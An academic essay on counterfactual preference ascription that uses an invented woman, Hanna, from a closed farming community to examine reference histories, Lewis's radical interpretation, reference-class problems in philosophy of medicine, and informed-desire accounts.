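# Choosing the reference history when saying what a person would have wanted

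## What it means to say what a person would have wanted

People often have to act on someone else's wishes when they cannot follow what that person says. A daughter chooses treatment for an unconscious father. A judge rules on the care of a patient who left no instructions, or an official plans a service for people who have never had the chance to use one. The usual standard in such cases is what the person "would have wanted". This question concerns a life, or a state of mind, that did not occur, and the answer can change depending on which alternative one has in mind. Philosophers call statements about what would be true if something else were true counterfactuals.

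### The case of Hanna

Hanna, an invented person, is 30 and grew up in a closed farming community. She declines further schooling and hands her wages to the elders. She falsely believes that the elders put part of each wage aside for her old age. She also knows that families shun members who go away to study by no longer speaking to them. Suppose an outsider asks what Hanna would have wanted had her life gone differently, and gets the following answers.

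| Life imagined | Further schooling | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Her actual life | Declines it | Hands them to the elders |
| A typical upbringing for the surrounding country | Wants it | Wants to keep them |
| Her own community, with more information | Does not want it | Wants to keep them |
| Her own community, with no threat of shunning | Wants it | Still wants to share them |

These entries are assumed for the example, and for a real person each would need evidence. No two rows match. An interpreter who reports only that Hanna "would have wanted to go to school" could be relying on the typical upbringing or on the life without shunning, and the answers about her money are opposite in those two lives.

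The *subject* is the person whose desires are at issue, here Hanna. The *interpreter* is whoever ascribes desires to her, such as a relative, a court, a researcher, an official or a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". On this account, "Hanna wants schooling" means that she ranks schooling above going without it. A claim of this kind is a *preference ascription*. The philosopher Daniel Hausman goes further and takes a preference to be a judgement that takes everything into account, a view that *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) disputes as an account of economics. Hausman's stronger reading is more useful in Hanna's case, because she may like the thought of a classroom and still, all things considered, prefer to stay on good terms with her mother.

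A *counterfactual preference* is one that the subject would have had if some part of their life had been different. The alternative life against which the interpreter judges "would have wanted" is the *reference history*, written H. Then:

D(S, H) = the desires that subject S would now have if history H had been S's life.

In a *typical-upbringing history*, the subject grew up as members of some comparison group usually do. In an *informed history*, the subject knew relevant facts that they actually lacked. An *uncoerced history* leaves out the threats, domination or injustice that shaped the subject's desires. D(Hanna, typical upbringing) contains preferences for schooling and for keeping her wages, while D(Hanna, informed) contains only the preference about wages. If H is the life she actually led, D(Hanna, H) is what she wants today. The phrase "what Hanna would have wanted" is therefore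 incomplete until someone specifies H.

### Similar in what respect?

The most influential account of counterfactuals comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. A counterfactual is true if its "then" clause holds in those worlds that are most like the actual world among the ones where its "if" clause is true. *A Theory of Conditionals* (Stalnaker 1968) expresses this with a selection function f. Given a supposition A and the actual world w, f(A, w) is a world where A is true and which otherwise differs minimally from w. "If A, then B" is true exactly when B is true in f(A, w).

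Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, counts the counterfactual as true if some world where A and C both hold is more similar to ours, overall, than any world where A holds and C does not. This rule does not require a single nearest world. The difference matters when Hanna wants schooling in some of the equally near versions of her other life but not in others. On Stalnaker's rule, once someone has fixed f, either she would have wanted schooling or she would have not wanted it, whereas on Lewis's rule both claims can be false.

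Neither rule settles what counts as similar. If Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) credits the example to W. V. Quine. The bomb sounds right if the conversation is about Caesar's brutality, but catapults sound right if it is about his weapons. The formal rules and all the facts together may still not determine whether a counterfactual is true, which Stalnaker called the pragmatic problem. Lewis called his own general analysis "only a skeleton", to which each context must add a similarity relation. Two interpreters could therefore agree on every fact about Hanna's actual life and still disagree about what she would have wanted, without either being mistaken.

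Lewis did propose weights for ordinary cases, in reply to an objection from Kit Fine. Suppose that no nuclear war ever happens. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" still seems true, although a world where he presses it and the signal fails looks much more like ours. Lewis answered by ranking the respects of similarity:

1. Avoid large and widespread breaches of natural law.
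2. Keep an exact match with actual events over as much of space and time as possible.
3. Avoid even small breaches of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance, even in matters people care about.

The last item applies directly to Hanna. If she had grown up in town, but then happened to join the same community and came to hold the same views, her life at 30 would closely resemble her actual one. That resemblance counts for almost nothing in Lewis's ranking. An interpreter has to follow the consequences of the different childhood, and may not adjust them to make her more like the actual Hanna.

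Even with those weights, "if Hanna had grown up differently" does little to settle what she would have wanted, because it could be true in so many ways. She might have had a kinder teacher, parents who left the farm when she was twelve, or a childhood in a city on another continent. If the interpreter looks for the smallest change from what actually happened, they will choose the kinder teacher, and Hanna's desires will probably stay as they are.

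Ordinary listeners do not seem to interpret such claims that way. In *Unspecific antecedents*, Schwarz considers someone who usually runs in the morning or the early afternoon and says, "If I had gone for a run today, I would feel less tired." The speaker seems to be making a claim about runs at both of those times, but not about a run at 3 am. If "grown up differently" likewise covers every realistic childhood, it includes some that leave Hanna eager for school and some that do not, so hardly any statement of what she "would have wanted" is true. It is therefore sensible to say which different childhood one means.

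Adding detail can also reverse the verdict. A match would have lit if struck, but not if struck in a room without oxygen. Similarly, Hanna might have wanted schooling if she had come from town, but might not have if she had also had a family shop to take over.

Wording also affects whose history we imagine changing. *Change the Subject* (McHugh, 2026) describes Amy, who has harsh parents, and Beth, who has nice ones; each is happy only if her parents are nice. "If Amy were Beth's sister, they would both be happy" seems true, but "If Beth were Amy's sister, they would both be happy" seems false, though the two suppositions describe the same relation. McHugh generalises that people tend to vary whatever the grammatical subject names and hold the object fixed. So "if Hanna had been the schoolteacher's sister" moves Hanna into the schoolteacher's family, and "if the schoolteacher had been Hanna's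 sister" moves the schoolteacher onto the farm.

Some philosophers take all this as a reason to drop similarity. The linguist Angelika Kratzer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complains that the theory is vague where people's intuitions are fairly sharp. One rival, interventionism, starts from a model of what causes what. The analyst sets one variable, cuts the links from its usual causes, and works out the consequences. This procedure is tidier and probably a better guide for anyone with data. But it still requires a choice of H, because somebody has to decide which variable stands for "upbringing" and what it affects. Schwarz observes that the approach is simple only once one has the right causal model, and that getting the model right takes careful judgement.

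### A different past, a different mind, different options

"Would have wanted" can refer to three kinds of hypothetical change, and people easily shift from one to another. One can change Hanna's past, so that she grew up in town. One can leave the thirty years alone and change her present state of mind, so that she wakes up tomorrow knowing where her wages go. Or one can leave both alone and change her options, say by having the elders announce an end to shunning.

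Lewis gives a case that separates the first two. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If we hold the quarrel fixed, Jack would not help if Jim asked him today. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after a quarrel, so one can also argue that if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help. Lewis calls the second argument back-tracking. He allows that special contexts make it correct, but on his standard reading the past stays as it was until shortly before the supposed change.

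"If Hanna wanted schooling today" can be read in both ways. On the standard reading, she has the same parents and faith, and something small has changed in her, so that she wants to study but still dreads being shunned for it. On the back-tracking reading, she would have to have grown up somewhere else and may never have heard of shunning. "If she had known more" is open in the same way, since she could have learned the truth about her wages last week or at fifteen. An interpreter can also write the late discovery as a reference history that matches her actual life until last week, but should then state the date.

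An example from Stalnaker shows what goes wrong when someone treats the two as the same. If J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist. If he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It does not follow that a Russian-born Hoover would have been a traitor. Likewise, if Hanna came from town, she would want to keep her wages, and if she wanted to keep her wages, she would be at odds with the elders. But a Hanna from town would have no elders to be at odds with. Her wish to keep her pay belongs to a life in which nobody asks her for it, and attributing that wish to the Hanna who lives on the farm requires a further argument.

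Changing a person's options can change what they choose without changing their preferences. Suppose Hanna would most like to go to school and have her family still speak to her. Her second choice is to keep her family and forgo school, and her last is to go to school and lose her family. She declines school under the threat of shunning, but if the elders lifted the threat, she would enrol with the same ranking. In that case the last row of the table, "no threat of shunning", describes something she already wants, and no alternative past is needed to find it. But it could also be that she would have become curious about books only if she had grown up without the threat. Then the preference for schooling is counterfactual, and lifting the threat tomorrow would not lead her to enrol. The row fits both cases, so an interpreter who uses it has to settle which one is meant.

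### When there is reason to ask

D(S, H) is usually unnecessary because the subject has a view and can state it. It matters when the subject has no present view, or has one that is based on a mistake or resulted from pressure.

A person can lack a preference in several ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences sorts by whether and how the gap could be filled. Sometimes the person already has a complete ranking that a little reflection would reveal. If Hanna has never considered whether she would rather learn nursing or bookkeeping, a conversation may be enough. Sometimes several answers are possible and nothing about her yet settles which she would reach. A reference history will then give an answer, but the interpreter partly supplies the preference by choosing that history. Other gaps may never be filled. For example, a person may be unable to rank the destruction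 of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. Even if she would have had a ranking in some other life, it does not follow that she has one now.

In its General Comment No. 1 of 2014, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities considers cases in which significant efforts still can't establish what a person wants. Others should then go by the "best interpretation" of what that person wills and prefers. The legal scholar Paul Skowron warns against reading "best" as "true", meaning whatever most accurately represents the person's will. The warning is fair, since an interpretation could be best by some standard other than accuracy, and a reader would want to know which standard is meant.

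Hanna hands over her wages partly because she believes in savings that do not exist, and she refuses school partly because she fears losing her family. The mistake and the pressure each give an interpreter a specific reason to wonder what she would want without it. Philosophers raise a related doubt about adaptive preferences, which people form or change because they have few or poor options.

An unusual desire is not by itself a reason to question it. The law of England and Wales has a similar rule about mental capacity, the ability to make a decision for oneself. Under section 1 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, as reproduced in Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 s1*, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise. According to a staff guide from Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust, people may make decisions that others regard as "unwise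 or eccentric". Capacity and the origin of a desire are separate issues, but in both it is a mistake to infer a defect in the person merely from what they choose. What counts as unusual also depends on the community. Handing one's wages to the elders is ordinary on Hanna's road, though it would be odd in the nearest town.

### Where the interpreter's own values can come in

An *evaluative input* is a judgement about what is good, right or reasonable that someone uses in working out D(S, H). An interpreter can use one when selecting the history. To give Hanna a typical upbringing, he needs a *reference class*, the group whose members fix what counts as typical for her. It could be the whole country, farming families, or other closed communities. He might choose the whole country because statistics are available for it, but his choice is plainly evaluative only if he makes it because he thinks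 children ought to grow up as they typically do there.

The way a history is described can also affect the choice of reference history. "The elders threaten her with shunning" and "her relatives prefer the company of fellow believers" could be reports of the same conduct. Someone constructing an uncoerced history will remove that conduct under the first description but may well keep it under the second.

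A short description of the history also leaves many details open. A Hanna who grew up in town needs parents, money, neighbours and perhaps a church. The interpreter can base these on records of how such families live, or fill them in with whatever seems reasonable. An interpreter who values education may give her parents who read to her at night, and then conclude that she would have wanted to go to school, without noticing that their own choice of details led to that conclusion.

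## Assuming a typical upbringing

When Hanna cannot tell an interpreter what she wants, or he doubts what she tells him, the simplest assumption is that she would want what most people want. People make this assumption constantly, as when a nurse gives an unconscious patient pain relief without first wondering whether he is one of the few who would refuse it. But anyone who applies it to a life as unusual as Hanna's has to defend it and say who "most people" are.

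### Lewis on interpreting a stranger

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, but nothing yet about his mind. We know how his body moves, what light and sound reach him, his whole physical history, and what in him would cause what. Lewis asks what Karl believes, what he wants, and what his words mean, given these physical facts. He wants to know how the facts make it true that Karl wants one thing rather than another. He uses the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise this question, not to propose a way of finding out the answers, and he points out that real interpreters know less.

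Lewis's answer starts from a general theory of persons, meaning the common-sense platitudes about how beliefs, desires, perception and behaviour normally fit together. Interpreting Karl means filling in that theory for him. Lewis lists six principles that the interpretation should satisfy, at least roughly. Four of them chiefly concern Karl's language. For example, his beliefs should come out the same whether we state them in his words or in ours. The two that matter for Hanna are the Rationalization Principle and the Principle of Charity.

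Under the Rationalization Principle, we ascribe to Karl beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, for example, he must have beliefs and desires that made raising it a good idea. Lewis spells this out with decision theory. He considers a set of things Karl could do at a given moment, exactly one of which must happen. Each has an expected utility, which is the value Karl places on its possible results, weighted by how likely he thinks they are. Whatever Karl actually does should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it.

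Under the Principle of Charity, we represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to. In the crude version, we ascribe our own desires to him wherever the other principles let us. Lewis thinks it more charitable to make allowances for Karl's life. We should not ascribe to him desires of ours that he has had no reason to share, and we should ascribe to him the mistakes we would have made with evidence and training like his.

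He makes the improved version more exact by supposing that Karl and we have two things in common. One is an inductive method, I, which leads from evidence to beliefs. The other is a system of basic intrinsic values, V, covering what a person wants for its own sake. V leads from beliefs to desires. In a compressed notation:

- V(I(our evidence)) ≈ our desires
- V(I(Karl's evidence)) ≈ Karl's desires

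Karl may therefore want very different things from us, but the differences should come mostly from what his life has shown him.

We judge what Karl "ought" to want by our own standard. Lewis accepts that this is only our opinion, but replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This answers anyone who hopes to judge what is reasonable without using their own judgement, but it is less effective against someone who would look at what people like Karl do want instead of asking what he ought to want. Lewis later moved some way towards that approach.

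The improved principle keeps Karl's life as it was and imagines us living it, whereas "What would Hanna have wanted?" keeps Hanna and changes the life. But if I and V are Hanna's, and she would have kept them whatever happened to her, we can replace her evidence with ours, and the result, D(Hanna, our history), is approximately what we want. Lewis does not put it this way, but an interpreter who applies his principle strictly has already taken a view on what Hanna would have wanted if she had grown up as he did. Whether that upbringing is typical depends on the interpreter, and one who was a professor's son and went to boarding school would be assuming quite an unusual one.

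### Two explanations of one refusal

An example with invented numbers shows how the two principles work together. Let Hanna's present position have a utility of 0 and the loss of her family −100. Let u be the utility of schooling to her, and let p be her estimate of the chance that her family will shun her if she enrols. The expected utility of enrolling is then u − 100p, and she declines if this is negative.

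Perhaps she is keen on schooling (u = 40) but thinks shunning very likely (p = 0.9), so enrolling has an expected utility of 40 − 90 = −50. Or perhaps she dislikes schooling (u = −20) and thinks shunning unlikely (p = 0.1), so enrolling has an expected utility of −20 − 10 = −30. Both pairs of belief and desire make declining the better choice, and the Rationalization Principle gives no reason to prefer either pair.

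Under the Principle of Charity, the interpreter should describe Hanna as keen to study but afraid of being shunned. She has seen families in her community stop speaking to people who left to study. Anyone with that evidence and a sensible inductive method would think shunning likely, so the interpreter should not ascribe p = 0.1 to her without some special reason. He also values schooling himself, which counts in favour of u = 40.

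This result seems reasonable, but the reason based on belief is much stronger than the one based on desire. This becomes clear if we correct the averse Hanna's belief about shunning but leave her desire unchanged.

| Hanna as interpreted | Worth of schooling, u | Chance of shunning, p | Enrolling, u − 100p | Enrolling if nobody shunned her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen but afraid | 40 | 0.9 | −50 | 40 |
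| Averse, expects little shunning | −20 | 0.1 | −30 | −20 |
| Averse and afraid | −20 | 0.9 | −110 | −20 |

The averse and afraid Hanna has the same well-founded belief as the keen one, so the only remaining objection to this reading is that she does not want what the interpreter wants. If the interpreter were one of the elders and thought schooling worth −20, crude charity would lead him to the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Hanna's refusal shows very little about u. If p is 0.9, she will decline at any value of u below 90, and a crudely charitable interpreter chooses among those values according to his own preferences. But an interpreter who valued schooling at 95 could not ascribe that figure to Hanna, because she would then have enrolled.

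The improved version can give a different answer, which depends on facts about Hanna. Suppose she and the interpreter share the same basic values, with learning worth 40 to each of them and losing their faith worth −100. If the elders have taught Hanna that school destroys the faith of six students in ten, schooling is worth 40 − 60 = −20 to her. She is averse to it even though her values are not strange. If she had grown up in town and never heard the claim, the same values would make schooling worth 40 to her. An interpreter who follows Lewis's improved principle therefore has to find out what the elders taught before he decides what Hanna wants now. If she does share his basic values, he can then say what she would have wanted without that teaching.

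The last column of the table suggests another way to decide between the explanations. If the threat is removed, the keen Hanna enrols and both averse ones stay at home. Lewis's all-knowing interpreter would know which of these Hanna would do, because Lewis counts causal and counterfactual facts among the physical facts about a person. That knowledge might separate the explanations without charity. Someone deciding for the real Hanna usually lacks it, and so has to rely on charity much more than Lewis's interpreter would.

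### Whether Karl is basically like us

The philosopher Adrian Piper (2013), in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects to this way of understanding other people. When we interpret Karl by asking what we would want in his place, we adopt the "comforting supposition that Karl really is basically just like us", apart from superficial differences in life history, background or appearance. Piper grants that the motive may be a decent one, since it counters hostility to people from other cultures. But she argues that we end up disregarding real differences between what moves Karl and what moves us, and without those differences the problem of interpreting him would hardly matter. This makes his actual motives harder to discover, and we go on being puzzled when an innocuous conversation with him goes wrong.

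Lewis's partial answer is to insist on the word "approximately", which allows for a Karl who is fundamentally unlike us. We know by common sense, he writes, that Karl's training may have altered his inductive method and his basic values as well as his evidence. Karl may have learned to beware of hasty generalisation, for example, or to like raw eel. If we also knew by common sense how a given training affects people, we could build that into the principle. Otherwise, we have to leave these effects out of the principle and avoid applying it too strictly.

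He does not say how much difference to allow. A taste for raw eel is an easy case, because nobody's picture of Karl depends on it. But suppose thirty years in the community have taught Hanna to value obedience for its own sake, as much as the interpreter values making up his own mind. If "approximately" covers that difference, they no longer share V, and the step from "she has our evidence" to "she has our desires" fails. If it does not, the interpreter has to keep looking for a belief that, combined with his own values, would explain her conduct, and he can nearly always invent one. Piper's objection is strongest when there is little evidence about the person, because the result then depends mostly on the interpreter's defaults.

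Piper also objects that, on one way of using the two principles, anything Karl does will confirm them. The figures for Hanna support this, since if she had enrolled, other values of u and p would have explained it equally well. This might not trouble Lewis, because he takes the principles partly to define "belief" and "desire", and a definition does not have to be refutable. But it should concern an interpreter, because a good fit between Hanna's conduct and his account of her is then no evidence that the account is correct.

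### The defective calculator

In a postscript published nine years later in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) concedes that he had put the problem too individualistically. He says it would be right to interpret Karl alone if Karl were a unique being, but if Karl is human, we should look for the interpretation that works best for humans in general and then apply it to him.

Lewis's example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17 because of what that state causes in machines of this model. Suppose one 58C has a manufacturing defect, so that the same state has different effects in it. Someone who examined only this machine would have no reason to connect the state with that number. Lewis thinks the defective machine still has 6099241494 in register 17, because that is what the state means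 in a 58C. In the same way, Karl desires fame if he is in the state that counts as desiring fame for his kind, even if the best interpretation of Karl in isolation would not include that desire.

Suppose scientists could identify a brain state that leads most people to seek out books and classes. Hanna is in that state, but she has learned to fear where it leads, so it makes her take a longer route to avoid passing the school. She seems to have an aversion to school if we interpret the state only by what it does in her, but she wants to learn if we interpret it by what it does in most people.

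On Lewis's account, if Hanna is not in the state at all, she does not have the desire, however many other people do. He lets us use other people to decide what Hanna's states mean, but not which states she is in. A typical-upbringing history also assumes that the usual childhood would have put Hanna into the state that it puts most children into. That may well be true, but the calculator example does not support it, because nobody supposes that the defective machine would be storing the usual number if it had been made correctly.

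Lewis also recognizes that Karl belongs to many kinds, some broader than others, and that it may be unclear which counts as "his kind". If different choices lead to conflicting desires, Lewis accepts that to that extent there is no fact about what Karl wants, though he describes two ways we might still talk about Karl's desires. He also allows that humans might differ so much in their "hardware" that Karl's kind contains only Karl and the people he might have been, in which case we would be back to interpreting him alone.

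The difficulty hardly arises with the calculator, because the manufacturer built it to a specification and gave the model a name. Hanna has no equivalent of a model name, and she can be grouped with other human beings, citizens of her country, farmers' daughters or members of her community.

### Which group is hers?

Suppose that surveys give the following shares of people who want further schooling, all of them invented:

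- 85% of adults in the country
- 60% of adults in Hanna's rural region
- 30% of adults who grew up in her community in mild families, which seldom mentioned shunning

If an interpreter knows nothing else about Hanna, the chance that she would have wanted schooling is 0.85 (national), 0.60 (regional) or 0.30 (mild families), depending on which of these upbringings he imagines. If he goes with the majority, he will conclude from the national and regional figures that she would have wanted it, and from the figure for mild families that she would not have. He should expect to be wrong about 15, 40 and 30 people in a hundred respectively, so the regional figure is the weakest basis for a verdict. This is the reference-class problem, in which one person belongs to many groups with different rates, and he cannot tell from the rates which one to use.

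An insurer's standard solution is to use the narrowest group for which there are good data. Figures for thirty-year-old drivers from Hanna's village describe such a driver better than figures for all adults do. This works well for predictions about Hanna as she is, but badly for a counterfactual, because each time the interpreter narrows the group, he puts back part of the life he set out to change. Using the regional figure puts back farm work and the distance to the nearest college. Using the figure for mild families also puts back the faith, the elders and at least the possibility of shunning. If he keeps narrowing, he ends with a group containing only Hanna, living her actual life, in which she declines.

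Averaging does not help either, because the result would depend on how many groups the interpreter happened to think of. The mean of the three figures is about 58%, which favors schooling. But if someone adds another of Hanna's groups, say closed religious communities around the world at 20%, the mean falls to just under 49% and no longer favors schooling. Also, no child has had an upbringing that is the average of a national, a regional and a sectarian one.

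Any such figure may also be a poor guide to one person. Hanna may have asked so many questions as a child that her aunts complained, and no survey of her country or region would reflect that. At least one court has refused to infer what a particular patient would have wanted from what most patients choose. Such a figure is a reasonable starting point when nothing is known about the person, but people acting for a relative or a long-standing patient rarely know so little.

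### Boorse and Kingma on comparison groups

Philosophers of medicine have argued for decades about whether the facts alone can determine the right group, because the most influential attempt to define health without value judgements depends on the answer. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, Boorse (1977) defines health as the absence of disease, which he explains as the ability to perform all the typical physiological functions with at least typical efficiency. He considers this definition as free of values as any statement about biological function. What is typical differs between groups, so Boorse compares each person with others of the same age group, sex and race.

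Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, accepts that Boorse needs to compare people within groups rather than with the whole species. For example, a level of testosterone that is normal for men generally counts as a disorder in a woman. But other groups produce absurd results. If unusually heavy drinkers formed their own reference class, their damaged livers would be typical for that class and would count as healthy under the theory. Boorse has to exclude the class, but he cannot justify this by saying that its members have diseased livers, because his theory is supposed to explain what disease is.

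Boorse's criterion is that a reference class should be a "natural class of organisms of uniform functional design". Kingma tries each word in turn.

*Natural* cannot mean "occurring in nature", because the class of people with a given disease occurs in nature too. Nor can it mean "common", since queen bees surely form a proper class although they are very rare, and short-sightedness is common without defining one. If it means that the members share some underlying nature, people with Down's syndrome seem to qualify as much as men do.

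*Uniform* fails because people with the same genetic syndrome can resemble one another closely, which is how doctors recognise them.

Defining *design* as what is innate or in the genes would include Huntington's disease, and defining it as what natural selection maintains would include sickle-cell anaemia. Boorse in any case rejects the idea that evolution is relevant to function and health.

Kingma then compares Boorse's theory with a rival that differs only by adding one reference class, sexual orientation. Under Boorse's theory, homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with reproductive functioning that is typical of men in general. (Boorse adds that this does not make it bad or in need of treatment.) Under the rival theory, it is healthy because it is typical of its class. Whether homosexuality is a disease thus depends on whether sexual orientation is an appropriate reference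 class, and Kingma finds no empirical fact that settles this. She concludes that Boorse's theory is free of values only after someone has chosen the reference classes, and that this choice is a value judgment.

Kingma expects Boorse to reply that a choice between concepts does not put values into the concepts. He had written elsewhere that choosing wood over concrete for a house is an evaluative choice, but "wood" is not an evaluative word. Kingma accepts this but thinks it does not help Boorse, because people wanted his theory to settle what counts as a disease, and they have to settle that themselves when they choose the reference classes. *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture* (Binney, 2022) quotes Boorse's later reply that medicine already has a concept of health, which he is trying to describe, whereas Kingma's rival concepts "exist only in the minds of philosophers".

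In *Reference-Class Problems Are Real*, Binney answers with the example of osteoporosis, which the World Health Organization defined in 1994 as a bone mineral density at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults. Doctors therefore compare an eighty-year-old woman with young women, although her bones may be typical for her age. They often compare elderly men with young women too, which ignores both age and sex. They do this to predict fractures. Bones normally weaken with age, so comparing patients with other eighty-year-olds would give a normal result to many people who are likely to break a hip. Binney adds that when doctors assess children's bones, they also consider puberty, among other things, and adjust the comparison group using what they already know about health and disease.

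Boorse had noticed the difficulty with osteoporosis. He suggests that old age may not be a proper stage of human life, in which case young adults would be the right standard for everyone older. But he admits that this would make the menopause a disease, which medicine does not seem ready to accept. Binney's argument is stronger, at least for osteoporosis, because he can point to doctors choosing a reference group for a purpose that has nothing to do with natural classes.

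Others have looked for a rule that excludes classes like the heavy drinkers without appealing to values. Jakub Wiśniewski proposed admitting only natural classes whose shared features do not reduce survival and reproduction below the average for the species. Kingma (2012), in *A note on being healthy*, grants that this deals with several of her examples, but points out that women outlive men in nearly all human societies, so the rule seems to risk excluding men as a reference class. The debate has since become less polarised. Veit (2025), in *Why the concepts of health and disease cannot be grounded in social justice alone*, observes that more and more philosophers defend hybrid accounts.

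Hanna's interpreter faces another version of the heavy-drinker problem. She certainly belongs to the group of people who grew up under a threat of shunning, and we can suppose that most of them decline further schooling. If they are her reference class, her upbringing was already typical, and the interpreter has nothing to change. He will probably want to exclude this group because he thinks such an upbringing is bad for children. That may be a good reason, but the point of assuming a typical upbringing was to avoid judging which upbringings are good.

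Kingma's argument leaves a gap, because even if no fact picks out the right group, choosing one need not involve a judgement about what is good. An official who wants to know how many school places to build if the community opens up will use whichever group predicts enrolment best, and he can test that against later figures. His reason for asking determines the group. Hanna's sister wants to know what Hanna herself would have chosen, and she has no such test because nobody will ever observe the other life.

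### When "normal" slides towards "good"

Many interpreters imagine a normal childhood and ask what Hanna would have wanted after it, without comparing groups. Psychological experiments give some reason to distrust this shortcut. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, tested whether people's idea of what is normal follows what they think is average, what they think is ideal, or some mixture.

The first study recruited 92 people online and divided them at random into three groups. All three received the same 20 topics, such as hours of television a day or lies told a week. One group estimated the average amount, one gave the ideal amount, and one said what amount was normal. Because different people answered each question, nobody could adjust an answer about the normal to fit an earlier one about the ideal. For television, the mean answers were 4.00 hours for the average, 2.34 for the ideal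 and 3.03 for the normal, and the gaps were much wider for some other topics.

| Topic | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies told per week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Percentage of students who cheat in an exam | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Percentage of middle-school students who suffer bullying | 27.59 | 2.31 | 27.26 |
| Books read per year | 10.07 | 26.15 | 9.90 |

In 14 of the 20 topics, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal. Bear and Knobe also ran a regression, which estimates how much each of several quantities helps to predict another. In predicting the normal amount, the average had a weight of 0.70 and the ideal 0.33. The average alone accounted for 93% of the variation between topics, and adding the ideal raised this to 96%. The topics range from a few hours to thousands of calories, so any sensible guess would account for most of the variation, which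 left little for the ideal to add. The rows for bullying and books show that the ideal does not pull the normal amount toward it in every topic.

Three further studies tested whether this result was specific to the word "normal". When 101 other people rated amounts as large or small, the point at which an amount began to seem large depended almost entirely on the average, with a weight of 0.97 against 0.04 for the ideal. The ideal mattered much more in the next study, in which 542 people rated descriptions of things like teachers, dogs and grandmothers. Participants rated a sweet-natured grandmother who knits and tells stories as a more prototypical grandmother than one who also loves her grandchildren but sometimes gets grumpy, although they rated the grumpy one as more average.

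The last study is the most informative because Bear and Knobe controlled both the average and the ideal. They invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar", and showed 302 people a hundred of them for a second each. Every stagnar had a grade from A to F for how well it worked. Some participants saw mostly short ones and others mostly long ones, and the computer chose the best length at random for each person. Afterwards, participants adjusted a picture until it showed a normal stagnar. Both the average length and the best length influenced the length they chose, with weights of 0.23 and 0.32. So learning what is good can change what people take to be normal, even for an object they have never seen. In a companion experiment with 389 people, the best length also affected which stagnars seemed large. That result is somewhat weaker evidence, because Bear and Knobe report that they looked at the data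 after 150 participants, found no significant effect of the ideal, and recruited more people.

Bear and Knobe, with Bensinger, also repeated the television-and-lies study with a larger sample and found the same general pattern. In the first study, the normal had not fallen between the average and the ideal for six topics, and for three of those it again did not. Bear and Knobe take this as evidence that something besides the average and the ideal also affects what people consider normal. A replication by an independent team would be more convincing than one by the original researchers. Knobe has meanwhile extended the idea to disease, Boorse's subject, arguing that people's ordinary understanding of it also mixes how frequent something is with how good it is. He makes this argument in the abstract of a January 2026 lecture, which Bauer (2026) posted on the Experimental Philosophy Blog.

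None of these experiments asked about upbringings, and a good length for a hunting tool is not a moral ideal. But the topics in the first study included lying, bullying, exam cheating and calls to parents, the kind of details people use to picture a childhood. An interpreter who gives Hanna a "normal" childhood will probably imagine one with more honesty and less television than most children have. If he also thinks children ought to love learning, he may make her keener on school than 85% of the country would justify.

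In the stagnar study, Bear and Knobe also asked some participants to show an *average* stagnar instead of a normal one. These participants' answers did not move towards the best length and, if anything, moved slightly away from it. An interpreter who means "typical" should therefore ask how children in the chosen group usually live, without using the word "normal".

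## Assuming the person had known more

An interpreter who imagines Hanna with a typical upbringing replaces most of her own. He changes much less if he leaves her family, her faith and the farm as they are and supposes only that she had known more. An obvious first step is to correct her false belief about the savings.

Philosophers have developed this idea mostly as a theory of well-being. On a *full-information account*, what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew the relevant facts. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) credits John Stuart Mill with inspiring such accounts. On Mill's test, the better of two options for a person is the one they would prefer if they were fully acquainted with both and set moral considerations aside. Raymond Geuss calls a similar approach to people's real interests "perfect-knowledge".

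The interpreter asks what Hanna would have wanted, which is not quite the same as what is good for her. An informed Hanna might give half her wages to a sick neighbour, knowing this would leave her somewhat worse off. That gift belongs in a report of what she would have wanted, but a theory of her own good may leave it out. Sobel notes that full-information accounts of a person's good usually set aside some informed desires to allow for self-sacrifice. These accounts are still useful to an interpreter because developing them required saying exactly what "if she had known more" means.

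### Brandt's test and Railton's adviser

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tests desires by exposing them to facts. He calls this cognitive psychotherapy and defines it as "the whole process of confronting desires with relevant information" (quoted in Murphy 1999).

1. Take something the person wants, or is averse to.
2. Have them bring the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible, and at a time when the facts can affect them.
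3. See which desires survive, which disappear and which new ones arise.

For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy or be produced by it. Suppose a dog bit Hanna outside the school when she was six, and she has disliked the building ever since. If the dislike fades once she has thought clearly and often about the fact that the dog died twenty years ago, it was irrational. The test doesn't require anyone to tell her that school is good. Brandt also meant it to settle practical questions. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) retells an example in which a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles should ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

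In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton imagines an adviser for an actual person, A. The adviser, A+, is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knowledge of every fact about A's body, mind, history and surroundings. A+ makes no mistakes about how to get what he wants. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's condition and circumstances.

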